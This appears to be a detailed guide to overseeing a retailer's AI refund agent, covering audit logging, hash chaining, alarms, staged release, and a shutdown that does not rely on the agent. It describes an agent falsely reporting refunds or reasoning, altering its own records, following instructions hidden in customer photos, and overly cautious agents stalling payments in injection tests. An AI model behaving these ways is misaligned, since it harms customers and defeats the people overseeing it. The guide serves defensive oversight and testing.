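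A well-designed approval screen doesn't ensure that the reviewer decides correctly. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a clearer display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people overseeing an agent. They ran tests and inspected results, but missed hidden defects because they never gathered the evidence needed to find them. For a damage claim, the reviewer might need to check whether the same photo appeared in an earlier claim. Quillfield can disable the "approve" button until the reviewer answers that question.

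Reviewers will still disagree about some claims. *Oversight Has a Capacity* reports only moderate agreement among people who judged whether 125 agent actions were risky (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). Quillfield should occasionally give two reviewers the same claim. If their decisions often differ, the refund policy probably needs clearer wording.

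An approval should cover only the exact amount and order shown to the approver, and it should waive only the cap that caused the hold. The refund service should repeat the policy check just before it pays, because the customer may have opened a dispute with her bank while the request was waiting.

### Planted requests

Approval rates can't show whether reviewers are paying attention. A reviewer who approves 97% of requests may be careless, or 97% of the requests may be valid. Quillfield can find out by adding false requests to the queue, much as Anthropic's researchers did with dangerous commands.

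Each planted request should contain a fault that a careful reviewer could find from the screen, such as a photo of a different pan. The refund service keeps a hidden list of these requests and never pays them, even if a reviewer approves them. Quillfield should also plant some unusual but valid claims, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every false one. It should tell staff that the tests exist, but not which requests are tests.

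Three planted false requests a day would take nine minutes of review time and produce 60 results in 20 working days. If the reviewers caught 48 of them, the measured rate would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to judge the team but not one person, because a reviewer who caught 8 out of 10 could have a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

Quillfield should compare catch rates from the start and end of each shift. If the rate falls, shortening sessions is a better first response than warning the staff. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals by one person.

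The tests measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of fault that Quillfield thinks to plant. A high score for spotting mismatched photos wouldn't show that reviewers can recognise a well-prepared false claim.

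## Recording and reviewing every refund and credit

A well-prepared false claim can get past the policy check and an attentive reviewer. Quillfield may still catch it later by comparing it with other claims, but only if it has kept a complete and trustworthy record of each one. SP 800-53 covers these records in its AU controls and covers live monitoring in SI-4, part of the System and Information Integrity family.

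### What the audit controls require

The third column shows how Quillfield fills in the blanks that NIST leaves.

| Control | What it requires | What Quillfield does | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU-2, event logging | Choose which events to record and justify the choice | Records every request for money, including refusals, and every approval, customer message and rule change | All three |
| AU-12, record generation | Produce those records on chosen components | The refund service, approval queue, account system and login service each produce their own | All three |
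| AU-3, content | Show what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and who was involved | Adds versions, ledger facts and the rule applied | All three |
| AU-5, logging failure | Alert chosen people within a set time and take any further action chosen | Alerts the engineer on duty within a minute and stops payments | All three |
| AU-8, time stamps | Use system clocks, and UTC or a stated offset from it | Records times to the millisecond, with the offset | All three |
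| AU-9, protection | Prevent unauthorised access, changes and deletion, and alert chosen people to any | Uses a separate store that the agent can't reach | All three |
| AU-10, non-repudiation | Provide irrefutable evidence that a person or process took chosen actions | Signs approvals and payment instructions | High only |
| AU-11, retention | Keep records for a chosen period | Keeps payment records for four years and full conversations for 18 months | All three |

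AU-2 requires Quillfield to explain why the events it chooses to log would be enough to investigate an incident. Quillfield can test this with a hypothetical incident in which an attacker makes 40 requests that the policy check refuses, works out the caps, and then gets a $95 refund. A log of only completed refunds would show one ordinary payment, so Quillfield also records refusals.

AU-12 matters because no single component can record every refund and credit. If only the agent's application kept records, a clerk could add a $1,200 credit directly in the account system without leaving a record.

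NIST's SP 800-53B baselines require AU-10 only for high-impact systems. For high-impact cloud services, FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* requires it to cover at least adding, modifying, deleting, approving, sending and receiving data. Quillfield's system is moderate-impact, but the company applies AU-10 to two actions. The refund service signs each payment instruction with its own secret key, and a reviewer signs each approval with hers. A signature proves only which key someone used, so a reviewer could still claim that a thief had taken her key.

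If agents and staff share logins, these records can't show who issued a refund or credit. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) says insurers have agents that decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The foundation, a standards body for online identity, recommends that every log entry identify both the agent and the person or organisation it acts for.

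### Keeping the agent away from its own records

The agent must not be able to write, alter or delete its own audit records. An agent that can delete them could follow instructions hidden in a customer's photo to issue a credit and then erase the entry. Write access is also a risk because a model can generate "I have refunded you $64" without making the refund call, and could then put the same false statement in the audit record.

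Ordinary code should therefore create each entry from what it observes. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) follow the same rule in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. In their design, the code around the model produces every record and adds it to a store that the agent can't modify. Quillfield's records still include the agent's words, but only as quoted output.

Quillfield's staff need limits on their access to the logs too. AU-9(4), which is in the moderate baseline, restricts who may manage the logging functions because, NIST explains, people with privileged access might tamper with records of their own actions. At Quillfield, the refund service can add log entries but not change them, and the accountant can read but not edit them. TechInformed reports that the six agencies' guidance of May 2026 recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. Quillfield also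 applies this rule to its automatic clean-up software, because a wrong date in a script could erase a year of evidence.

The store runs in a separate cloud account with different administrators. Otherwise, someone who took over the refund service could take over the store too. AU-9(2) requires this kind of separation only in the high baseline, but it costs little. For cloud providers that serve federal agencies, FedRAMP's *Monitoring Logging and Auditing* (2026) calls for centralised, tamper-resistant logging.

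### Stopping refunds when logging fails

NIST's AU-5 control lets an organisation choose what its systems do when logging fails, such as shutting down, overwriting the oldest records or ceasing to produce records. Tarleton State University's *AU-5* requires the university's systems either to overwrite the oldest records or to shut down.

Overwriting old log entries is dangerous for a refund agent, because an attacker could send thousands of pointless requests to erase the entries about the fraud. Storage is also too cheap to justify overwriting. In tests by Shah and Kathrotia, a record of one action averaged 711 bytes. The combined Quillfield will handle about 1,330 refund and credit requests a day, so six entries for each would take up about 2 gigabytes a year, not counting photos.

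AU-5(4), which isn't in any baseline, calls for a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or reduced service if logging fails and no alternate logging is available. Quillfield chooses reduced service, so the agent still answers questions and accepts claims, but the refund service pays nothing until logging works again.

The order of the steps is important:

1. The refund service writes an entry stating that it is about to pay $80, with the request key.
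2. The audit store confirms that it has saved the entry. If no confirmation arrives within two seconds, the service holds the refund.
3. The service sends the refund to the processor.
4. The service writes another entry with the processor's answer.

If the service crashes after step 3, the audit store still has an entry with no result, so Quillfield knows to ask the processor what happened. If the service wrote its first entry only after paying, the same crash would leave Quillfield with no record of the payment.

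If refunds stop whenever the audit store fails, a two-hour failure would delay around 70 customers, at about 35 automatic refunds an hour. Anyone able to disable the store could also stop all refunds. A backup store reduces both problems. A delay is still easier to put right than a wrong refund, because Quillfield can pay the customer the next day but often can't recover money sent in error.

### A complete record of one $80 refund

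The customer with the dented stockpot has already received $135 in the past 30 days, so the policy check holds her $80 request. A reviewer approves it about an hour later. The full record looks like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Event and request key | Refund; order 51906, stockpot, claim 3310 |
| Times, November 17, 2026 (UTC−5) | Requested 14:06:31.204; held 14:06:31.377; approved 15:12:08.650; paid 15:12:10.912 |
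| Component | Refund service, server 2 |
| Agent | refund-agent |
| Customer | 7719, signed in with a password |
| Versions | Exact model name and release; instructions 31; refund policy 12; policy-check code 58 |
| Ledger facts read | One card payment of $80; no refund or dispute on this order; $135 returned to this customer in 30 days |
| Other facts read | Carrier delivered the order on November 11 |
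| Arguments requested | Order 51906, stockpot, $80.00, "arrived damaged" |
| Agent's stated reason | "Dent looks like rough handling by the carrier" (unverified) |
| Decision and rule | Held; 30-day customer cap, $215 against a limit of $200 |
| Approver | Reviewer 14; waived the 30-day customer cap only |
| Times the approval was used | 1 |
| Check before payment | Repeated at 15:12:09.118; permitted |
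| Payment reference | Processor's refund number RF-90417 |
| Result | Processor accepted $80.00 |
| Message to customer | "We've refunded $80.00 to your original card. It usually takes several days to arrive." Sent 15:12:14.030 |

Quillfield stores this as six entries, one each for the request, decision, approval, payment instruction, processor's answer and message. The components never edit earlier entries. Software combines the entries when someone opens the case, which AU-7 allows as long as it doesn't alter their original content or order.

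The record has to contain the ledger facts as they were when the check ran. An investigator who looked up the customer a month later would find a different 30-day total and might think the check was wrong. The version numbers are just as useful, provided Quillfield has kept a copy of every version it approved.

Shah and Kathrotia include a count of how often the system has used each approval. They cite earlier work showing that a system can act on one approval several times if an agent retries or restarts after a crash. For this refund, a count above 1 would mean the service had acted on the same approval more than once.

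### What the agent's stated reason shows

The stated reason shows what the model wrote but not why it requested the refund. The model generates an explanation as it does any other text, by producing words that fit its input. It might write "rough handling by the carrier" about a dented pot even if the customer's fourth angry message affected the decision more than the dent did.

Some systems also record the model's intermediate reasoning, and TechInformed reports that the six agencies advise monitoring it. This reasoning can help investigators, for example if it repeats an instruction hidden in a photo. But the model generates this text, and Shah and Kathrotia assume that a model may misreport what it read and why it acted.

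Quillfield can learn more by running the saved input 20 times with the same model version, then another 20 times without the photo. If the agent requests the refund just as often without the photo, the dent probably didn't decide the case. This test shows how the agent tends to behave, but it can't establish what caused the single request on November 17. Quillfield also can't run it once the supplier withdraws that model.

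### How hash chaining reveals tampering

*Hash chaining* links each audit entry to the one before it, so changing an entry later leaves a visible mismatch. It uses a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, always gives the same fingerprint for the same text and a completely different one if a single character changes. There is no known practical way to write a second text with the same fingerprint.

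For each new entry, the audit store:

1. joins the previous entry's fingerprint to the text of the new entry;
2. runs the result through the hash function;
3. saves the new fingerprint with the entry, ready for the next one.

In symbols, hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ + rₙ), where rₙ is the text of entry n, hₙ is its fingerprint, and the plus sign means joining the two. Here is a simplified chain, with invented fingerprints cut to four characters:

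| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent requested $80 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Policy check held the request | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | Reviewer 14 approved it | b940 | 2fd3 |
| 4 | Processor accepted $80 | 2fd3 | e58a |

Suppose a dishonest administrator changes "Reviewer 14" to "Reviewer 9". When the accountant recalculates the chain, entry 3 no longer produces the fingerprint 2fd3. The administrator could replace that fingerprint too, but then entry 4 wouldn't match. To hide the change, he would have to recalculate every fingerprint from entry 3 to the end of the chain, which a computer can do in seconds.

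Quillfield therefore needs a copy of the latest fingerprint that he can't change. Every hour, the store sends the fingerprint and the number of entries to the accountant's own system. If he rewrites anything older than the last copy, the chain no longer matches that copy. The copy also reveals entries missing from the end, which can't be detected from the chain alone because a shortened chain is still valid. Shah and Kathrotia describe an earlier system, Agent Flight Recorder, that used hash chains and detected edited, deleted and reordered entries in tests on artificial data.

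A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the store received it. If the carrier's system gave the wrong delivery date, or a thief signed in as customer 7719, the false entry would pass every later check. The chain also can't reveal an event that no component recorded. Shah and Kathrotia's design does not try to handle an attacker who controls the recording code or an operator who can rewrite the whole store.

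### Card numbers and personal data

A complete audit record doesn't need a card number, because the processor's reference identifies the payment. But customers sometimes type their card details into a chat, and an application that saves every message would save those too.

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to companies that accept cards, usually through their contracts with banks and processors. Several requirements in version 4.0.1 affect an agent's logs:

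- A merchant may not keep the card's security code, its PIN or the full contents of its magnetic stripe after the payment is authorised, even in encrypted form.
- If a merchant stores a full card number anywhere, including in a log, it must make the number unreadable, for example through encryption or by removing most of the digits.
- Screens may show no more than the leading digits that identify the issuer and the last four, except to staff with a business need to see more.
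- Logs from systems that handle card data need a daily review. The merchant must keep them for at least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available.

Quillfield's application removes card details before it saves a message or sends it to the model. It looks for strings of 13 to 19 digits that pass the checksum used in card numbers. A security code is harder to find because it has only three or four digits, so the application also removes short numbers that follow a card number or a word such as "CVV". Photos need a similar check, since a customer might send a picture of a card statement.

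Replacing a card number with an ordinary hash, a fingerprint computed from the number, isn't safe. If the record also shows the first six and last four digits of a 16-digit card, only a million combinations remain, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. PCI DSS therefore requires merchants that protect card numbers by hashing to use a *keyed hash*, which adds a secret key to the calculation.

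Under AU-3(3), an organisation limits the personal data in its audit records to a chosen list. NIST includes this control in its privacy baseline but not in any of its three security baselines. Quillfield's list includes the customer number but not the customer's name, email address or postal address. Quillfield keeps conversations and photos in a separate store with tighter access, because a customer or her AI agent may volunteer medical details.

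The audit entry contains only a keyed hash of the conversation. Quillfield can then delete the conversation without breaking the hash chain, because the entry doesn't change.

Quillfield chose its retention periods as a compromise, since FedRAMP sets none for AU-11. In most US states, customers have four years to sue over a sale of goods, so Quillfield keeps payment records and messages about money for that long. It deletes other conversation text and photos after 18 months unless a dispute is open. Moffatt's claim against Air Canada took about 15 months from the ticket purchase to the decision, so deleting this material much sooner could destroy evidence before a case ended.

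### Whether fuller records help investigators

Companies often record only the agent's tool calls. Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, tested whether recording more would help with multi-step agents. They also recorded the text that entered the model's input and its source, what the application removed when it shortened a long conversation, and what the agent saved to memory or passed to another agent.

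Half of the 240 multi-step tests were normal, and the other half contained six types of planted faults, including a hidden instruction with a false source, a forgotten user instruction and a reused approval.

| What the system recorded | Faults detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Faults traced to the exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| A standard trace of agent activity | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
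| Fuller records, checked by ordinary code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Fuller records, also checked by a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

When researchers removed the record of where each piece of text came from, the share of faults traced to the exact step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. The ordinary checks added 82 microseconds or less to a typical step, so speed is no reason to leave them out.

The gap between the methods would probably be smaller in practice. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the records and the tests, and several of the faults occur in places a tool-call log doesn't cover. They acknowledge that the method needs wider testing on live systems. Quillfield's agent also has short conversations and no memory of earlier chats, so some of the faults are very unlikely there.

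Recording the source of each piece of text is still worthwhile for Quillfield. If a customer writes "Source: Quillfield finance department" in a message, the application should label the text as coming from the customer. In an earlier study the two researchers cite, one planted line defeated a simple check that trusted labels written in the text itself. The long-conversation problem can affect refunds too. A customer might ask for a refund on the mugs only, and the application might drop that instruction when it summarises a long chat. In another study they cite, summaries kept an average of only 17% of such instructions from users.

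### Matching the records with the ledger

AU-6 requires an organisation to review its audit records regularly. The moderate baseline adds AU-6(3), which requires it to compare records from different stores. Quillfield's accountant does this every morning with three lists from the previous day: completed refunds in the audit store, refunds in the processor's report, and messages that told customers about money. She downloads the processor's report herself, so a fault in the refund service can't affect it.

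Software matches the lists by payment reference and request key, then compares each amount and result. Some differences are harmless. For example, if the processor uses UTC days, a refund at 8 p.m. in New York on November 17 appears in its report for November 18. The software waits one more day before flagging such items.

One morning, the audit store shows 941 refunds totalling $54,310. The processor's report shows 942 refunds totalling $54,338, a difference of one refund and $28. The extra refund is for a set of mugs and has no request key. The message list has a problem with the same order, because the agent told the customer that her refund had failed and the processor's report shows that it succeeded. The accountant pieces together what happened:

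- 10:14: The agent requested a $28 refund. The processor accepted it, but the connection dropped before its answer arrived, so the refund service recorded the result as unknown.
- 10:15: The agent told the customer that the refund had failed and asked her to phone.
- 10:32: The refund service checked with the processor and recorded that the refund had succeeded. Nobody told the customer.
- 10:41: A clerk took her call and issued another $28 through the processor's website.

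Quillfield lets the customer keep the extra $28, because recovering it would cost more. It then fixes two faults that could have cost far more. The application had let the model describe an unknown result as a failure. When the result is unknown, the application now sends a fixed sentence saying that Quillfield is checking the refund. Clerks could also issue refunds on the processor's website without the policy check, so Quillfield removes that permission. The accountant adds a correcting entry and leaves the original entries unchanged.

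Comparing only the daily totals can miss such errors. If another $28 refund had appeared in the audit store but not in the processor's report, the totals would have matched. Even when the payments agree, checking the messages would catch an assistant that cancelled two flights but said it had cancelled one, as in the Delta complaint.

Credits need a different comparison because no outside processor records them. The accountant starts with the total unspent credit from the day before, adds the day's credits from the audit store, and subtracts those that customers spent or Quillfield cancelled. If this gives $31,700 but customers' accounts hold $32,900, someone or something has added $1,200 without going through the refund service.

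### Alarms and reading samples

Daily matching is too slow to stop an overnight attack, and it can't detect a false claim if Quillfield paid it correctly. The SI-4 control covers live monitoring. Cloudaware's *SI-4 System Monitoring (L)(M)(H)* reproduces the control's wording, which includes tracking "specific types of transactions of interest", and lists it for all three baselines. Quillfield sets three alarms.

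The refund rate alarm measures dollars as well as the number of refunds. In a normal half hour, the agent pays about 18 automatic refunds totalling roughly $500. An attacker who reached every cap could get only 30 refunds in that time, which might look like a busy evening, but they would total $3,000. Quillfield therefore sets the alarm at $1,500 in any half hour. An attack at full speed would trigger it within about 15 minutes, but the alarm has to reach someone who can stop the agent.

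The repeated-customer alarm flags a third damage claim within 90 days. It also flags accounts that share a damage photo, device or address.

The third alarm goes off when unusually many refunds fall just below a cap. Suppose Quillfield normally pays 17 refunds a day between $90 and $100. If the claims are independent, chance would produce 30 or more on about one day a year, so 30 is a reasonable daily threshold. A faulty batch of $95 pans would also set off the alarm, so someone would have to look at the claims to find the cause.

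A patient fraud group could stay under that threshold. If 100 accounts each made one $95 claim over a month, they would add only three or four a day. But Quillfield would expect 510 such refunds in 30 days, and the count would rarely exceed that by more than about 70 by chance. An extra 100 would stand out, so Quillfield also checks the monthly count.

None of these alarms would detect an agent that wrongly approves 5% of ordinary claims, so someone has to read the conversations. Quillfield reviews 20 randomly chosen automatic refunds each day, which takes about an hour at three minutes each. After 20 working days it has 400 results. If 20 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a margin of about two percentage points. The estimate will be too low if reviewers miss convincing false claims, so they should also see the customer's earlier claims and any matching photos.

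## Testing, staged release and shutdown

Quillfield reads 20 conversations a day to learn how often its agent is wrong, but it learns this only after paying the refunds. SP 800-53 also calls for evidence before launch. Under CA-2, an organisation assesses whether its controls work as intended. Under CA-6, a senior official uses that evidence to decide whether the system may operate, and explicitly accepts the remaining risk. CA-7 then requires continuous monitoring, with measures and intervals that the organisation chooses. FedRAMP's *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring (CA)* includes all three controls in every baseline.

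### Five stages and their conditions

Quillfield gives the agent a little more authority at each of five stages instead of making a single launch decision. A *serious error* is a refund request for the wrong order or amount, a repeated request, or a false statement to a customer about money. A *misjudged claim* is a wrong decision about whether the customer deserves a refund.

| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | Who signs with the chief financial officer | What sends the agent back |
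|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Offline tests on invented cases | At least 90% of 200 cases correct in all eight runs, no serious errors, and no forbidden payment | Independent assessor | Any forbidden payment: fix the cause and repeat the tests |
| 2. Shadow run | No serious errors and at most 12 misjudged claims in 600 random cases | Head of support | A serious error: stage 1 |
| 3. A person approves every refund and credit | Four weeks with every payment matched to the ledger, and a successful shutdown drill | Company accountant | A double payment or false message: stage 1 |
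| 4. Automatic refunds up to $25 and credits up to $10 | Eight weeks within the error limit, and good results on the larger claims that people still approve | Head of support | Six errors in a week's sample of 100: stage 3 |
| 5. Automatic refunds up to $100 and credits up to $20 | A fresh review every six months | Head of support | The same error limit, or a failed drill: stage 3 |

The chief financial officer signs every time because she controls the budget that pays for mistakes. She first signs before the shadow run, which moves no money but uses real customers' data. NIST reserves the formal sign-off role for federal employees but notes that other organisations may have similar processes.

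Each authorisation states the caps and an end date. The refund service also enforces the end date by holding every automatic refund after that date. Otherwise, a six-month permission could run for years because nobody remembered to review it.

CA-2(1) requires independent assessors, so the people who built the agent shouldn't be the only ones to assess it. A small company may have nobody else, in which case NIST accepts an assessment by insiders if independent experts carefully review the results. Quillfield uses an engineer from another team and hires an outside tester for the attacks. CA-2(2), which FedRAMP includes only in its highest baseline, lists "malicious user testing" among the specialised assessments an organisation can choose.

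### What benchmarks show about refund policies

Published tests can help Quillfield choose a model and write its own stage 1 cases. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is an early example, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model played the customer, who might want to return a water bottle or cancel a flight. The agent had a written policy and tools that could change a database. Ordinary code then compared the final database with the task's one correct result.

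The researchers also introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate trials, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds 98% of the time at every task, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.98⁸, or about 85%. When an agent has succeeded in c of n trials at a task, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. An agent that succeeds in nine of ten trials scores 9/45, or 20%, for k = 8.

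Consistency matters at Quillfield because customers can retry a refused claim by starting a new chat. If the agent wrongly approves an invalid claim 2% of the time, a customer who tries eight times has a 15% chance of at least one approval.

In 2024 GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on a single attempt. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks, which is the chance of completing the same task in all of eight attempts, was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, with a 61% success rate, pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so the failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

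Scores on these older tasks have risen a great deal. *τ-knowledge*, from Sierra, which sells customer service agents and maintains the benchmark, reports that leading models now routinely exceed 80% on them. A secondary listing, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail*, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 91.9% on a newer version of the retail test. Even at that rate, an agent would have only about a 51% chance of succeeding eight times in a row if every task were equally hard.

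*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test in which agents must find the rules themselves, among 698 documents about an invented bank's products and procedures. A typical task required facts from about 19 documents and nine or ten tool calls. The best agent, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of tasks on one attempt, and no set-up succeeded in all four trials on more than 13.4% of tasks. Even when agents were given exactly the right documents, the best result was about 40%, so searching wasn't the only difficulty.

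Sierra later reported that GPT-5.5 scored 37.4% on one attempt and 20.6% on all four attempts. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranks Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 less than a percentage point behind. These scores may not be comparable with Sierra's, because Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted a newer version of the test in August. Quillfield should expect better results because its refund policy is much shorter than a bank's manual, which is a good reason to keep the policy short.

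An agent can also leave the final database correct after following a bad process. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could pass after issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm it. *CXBench* (2026) measured both outcome and process. Across seven models, 94.29% of banking runs reached the right outcome, but only 5.71% also followed the required steps. Some required steps may matter little to a customer. In the insurance tasks, for example, agents often failed to read a policy summary before checking whether the caller had authority to report a claim. Skipping an identity check is much worse, even if the caller turns out to be the right person.

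An agent can also fail a task without doing anything forbidden. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) ran 2,640 trials in which certain actions, values or changes were off limits. Agents respected every limit in 91.2% of trials but met all the requirements in only 66.8%. At Quillfield, the policy check would stop many of the forbidden refunds but wouldn't help a customer whose valid request the agent left unfinished.

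### Writing Quillfield's offline tests

These benchmarks contain errors that Quillfield could repeat. *J-tau* (2026) reports that τ-bench still includes tasks with no solution or with more than one defensible answer. In December 2025, the Princeton leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* withdrew one agent's results because the agent's file of worked examples contained test cases. Quillfield therefore has two people agree on each expected answer and keeps the test cases away from whoever writes the agent's instructions.

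In about half of the 132 customer service cases in *PersonaChatBench* (2026), the agent must approve or refuse by rule. In another 34 it must pass the case to someone else, in 12 the customer misremembers a fact, and in 10 the agent must first verify identity. In the remaining five, the correct action depends on whether the customer keeps pushing. This is a sensible starting mix for Quillfield's 200 cases, but Quillfield should base the final proportions on its own records.

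*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) describes six refund and support tasks worth imitating. In one, the user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, but the agent has no tool for issuing credits, so a correct reply doesn't confirm one. In another, a customer claims in a support ticket comment that staff have already agreed to a full refund. In the most awkward task, the company itself instructs the agent never to admit that a refund was denied and to say that the request is with Finance. Nobody has sent it there, so following the instruction would deceive the customer. Quillfield should test its own instructions for this kind of fault, because the policy check can't detect it.

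### Prompt injection tests with payment tools

*AgentDojo* (2024) tests agents against prompt injection by planting instructions in the data their tools return. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), *AgentDojo*'s banking set pairs 16 user tasks with nine malicious goals, making 144 attack cases. The user tasks include paying bills and refunding contacts.

In early tests against GPT-4o, attacks that planted text at the end of a tool's response succeeded up to 70% of the time on average. In tasks set in Slack, a workplace chat program, attacks succeeded 92% of the time, perhaps because the attackers controlled much of what the agent read. A refund agent is similarly exposed because customers supply both the complaint and the photo.

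Newer results can look much better, but part of the improvement may come from the agents' caution. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default instructions. However, the researchers inspected the runs and found that the agent often put off financial actions whose details were incomplete. Because an agent that makes no payments would also resist this attack, they added an instruction to act without asking for clarification. Quillfield should likewise account for caution by reporting blocked attacks together with the share of valid refunds the agent completed.

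Defences can also reduce that share. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), GPT-4o under attack completed 78% of the banking tasks with no defence, but only 34% with an injection detector. The paper also criticises AgentDojo. In one task, the planted text overwrote the bill the agent was supposed to pay, so even an agent that ignored the attack couldn't finish the task.

Quillfield counts an attack as successful if the agent requests the attacker's refund, even if the policy check refuses it. It then tests the policy check separately, assuming the attacker fully controls the model. Testers send the refund service the worst requests they can think of, such as a refund on a stranger's order, a refund one cent over a cap, or two simultaneous requests. Because the check is ordinary code, they can test every limit directly. To pass, the check must block every forbidden payment in these tests.

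### What 600 clean cases prove

In the shadow run, staff decide each case without seeing the agent's proposal. A third person settles any disagreement between staff and the agent without knowing which answer came from the agent. That person also judges some cases where staff and the agent agree, since both can make the same mistake.

Suppose 600 cases contain no serious errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that remains plausible, set this chance to 5%:

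(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 600 clean cases, the 95% upper bound on the serious error rate is 3/600, or 0.5%. The combined company will automatically decide 850 small requests a day, so even a test with no serious errors would be consistent with as many as four a day.

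The bound depends on how Quillfield collects the cases:

- The cases must be independent. Running 75 cases eight times each produces 600 results but nothing like 600 cases' worth of evidence, and 400 claims about one faulty kettle have the same problem. Quillfield draws its 600 at random from four weeks of requests.
- Someone must be able to recognise an error. If reviewers spot only 80% of them, the bound rises to 3/(0.8 × 600), or about 0.63%, which is five a day.
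- Quillfield must keep a record of failed attempts. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% has a 5% chance of passing any one test of 600 cases. If Quillfield repeated the test up to ten times, the agent would have a 40% chance of passing at least once.

Misjudged claims need a looser limit because a few are almost certain to occur. Twelve in 600 is an error rate of 2%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. At 850 requests a day averaging $28 each, that rate would cost about $476 a day, less than half the wages for reviewing every request.

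None of this applies to an attacker who chooses the cases. Suppose one unusual phrase makes the agent approve any claim, and it appears in one ordinary request in 10,000. A random sample of 600 would miss it 94% of the time. An attacker who discovered the phrase would put it in every message and succeed almost every time, whatever the test found. Attackers can also search systematically. AutoDojo has a model analyse why injections failed, which can guide the next attempt. Testing more random cases won't solve this, so Quillfield limits what a successful attacker can steal.

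### From approvals to higher caps

The shadow run can't reveal payment faults because the agent doesn't pay anyone. Stage 3 is meant to find these faults, such as a lost confirmation that leads to a second refund.

At stage 4 the agent pays small refunds by itself, while people continue to approve claims between $25 and $100. Customers have more reason to lie about a $95 pan than a $15 spatula, so good results with small claims don't prove that the agent can judge larger ones. Quillfield uses people's decisions on the larger claims to assess whether the higher cap is safe. It also waits eight weeks before raising the cap, because fraudsters need time to discover that some refunds have become automatic.

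CA-7 requires an organisation to plan how it will respond to what monitoring finds. Quillfield reviews 100 randomly chosen refunds each working week and returns the agent to stage 3 if six or more are wrong. An agent with a 2% error rate would reach that limit by chance about once in 60 weeks, while one with a 10% rate would reach it in the first week more than nine times in ten. At a 5% rate, the chance is only about 38% a week, so a moderate fault could last several weeks. A larger sample would find it sooner, but each conversation takes three minutes to read.

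### Stopping the agent

Some failures are too urgent for a weekly sample. IR-4 requires an organisation to prepare for incidents, detect and analyse them, contain them, remove the cause and recover. FedRAMP's *Incident Response (IR)* includes it in every FedRAMP baseline. For a refund agent, containment means stopping payments before anyone knows the cause:

1. The duty manager switches off automatic payments in the refund service, which then refuses every request from the agent's identity.
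2. An engineer revokes the agent's tokens, blocks new ones, and disables the processor key for automatic refunds. Staff use a different key, so their refunds still work.
3. The refund service holds every refund it has permitted but not yet sent. If a result is unknown, it asks the processor before staff can pay the same claim.
4. The application replaces the agent with a form and a fixed message, and sends requests to staff.
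5. The accountant preserves the conversations, records and software versions before engineers change anything.

The refund service checks the off switch on every request, because blocking new tokens leaves existing ones valid for up to 15 minutes. In that time, the agent could issue 15 more refunds at the hourly limit, totaling $1,500. The agent also has to leave the chat, because it could otherwise keep promising refunds it can no longer issue.

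None of these shutdown steps depends on the agent's cooperation. A message telling the agent to stop is only text in the model's input, and an attacker's instructions in the same input could override it. The application may also have frozen, or it may be resending old requests without calling the model. A reply of "I have stopped all refunds" wouldn't prove that refunds had stopped. The shutdown switch therefore works from a separate account that the agent can't access. One person can turn payments off, but two must agree to turn them back on.

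IR-4(5), which is in no FedRAMP baseline, calls for a system to disable itself when it detects specified violations. NIST warns that this can conflict with the need to keep a service running. Quillfield allows automatic shutdown only when the dollar-rate alarm goes off or when the processor shows a refund that the policy check never permitted. A false alarm would delay about 35 customers an hour, while a real attack at full speed could take $6,000 an hour.

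With the agent off, Quillfield needs nine reviewers instead of the usual two. If it had only five, each day they would clear 600 requests and the backlog would grow by 400. Quillfield therefore trains seven other clerks to decide refunds and creates accounts for them that it activates only during a shutdown.

### Finding affected customers and correcting errors

By the time someone notices a bad refund, the fault behind it has usually caused earlier ones. Quillfield uses the version numbers and facts in its audit records to find when the fault began, then checks every decision it could have affected. Staff also search the conversations, because the ledger doesn't show which customers the agent wrongly refused.

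| Error | What Quillfield does |
|---|---|
| Wrongly refused or underpaid | Pays the difference without asking the customer to claim again |
| Small overpayment to an honest customer | Lets her keep it |
| Large overpayment or double refund | Explains the error and asks for the money back, but never charges her card without consent |
| Mistaken credit, still unspent | Cancels it and tells the customer, unless the agent had promised it to her |
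| Written promise that the policy doesn't allow | Has a manager decide, and usually honours it if the customer relied on it |
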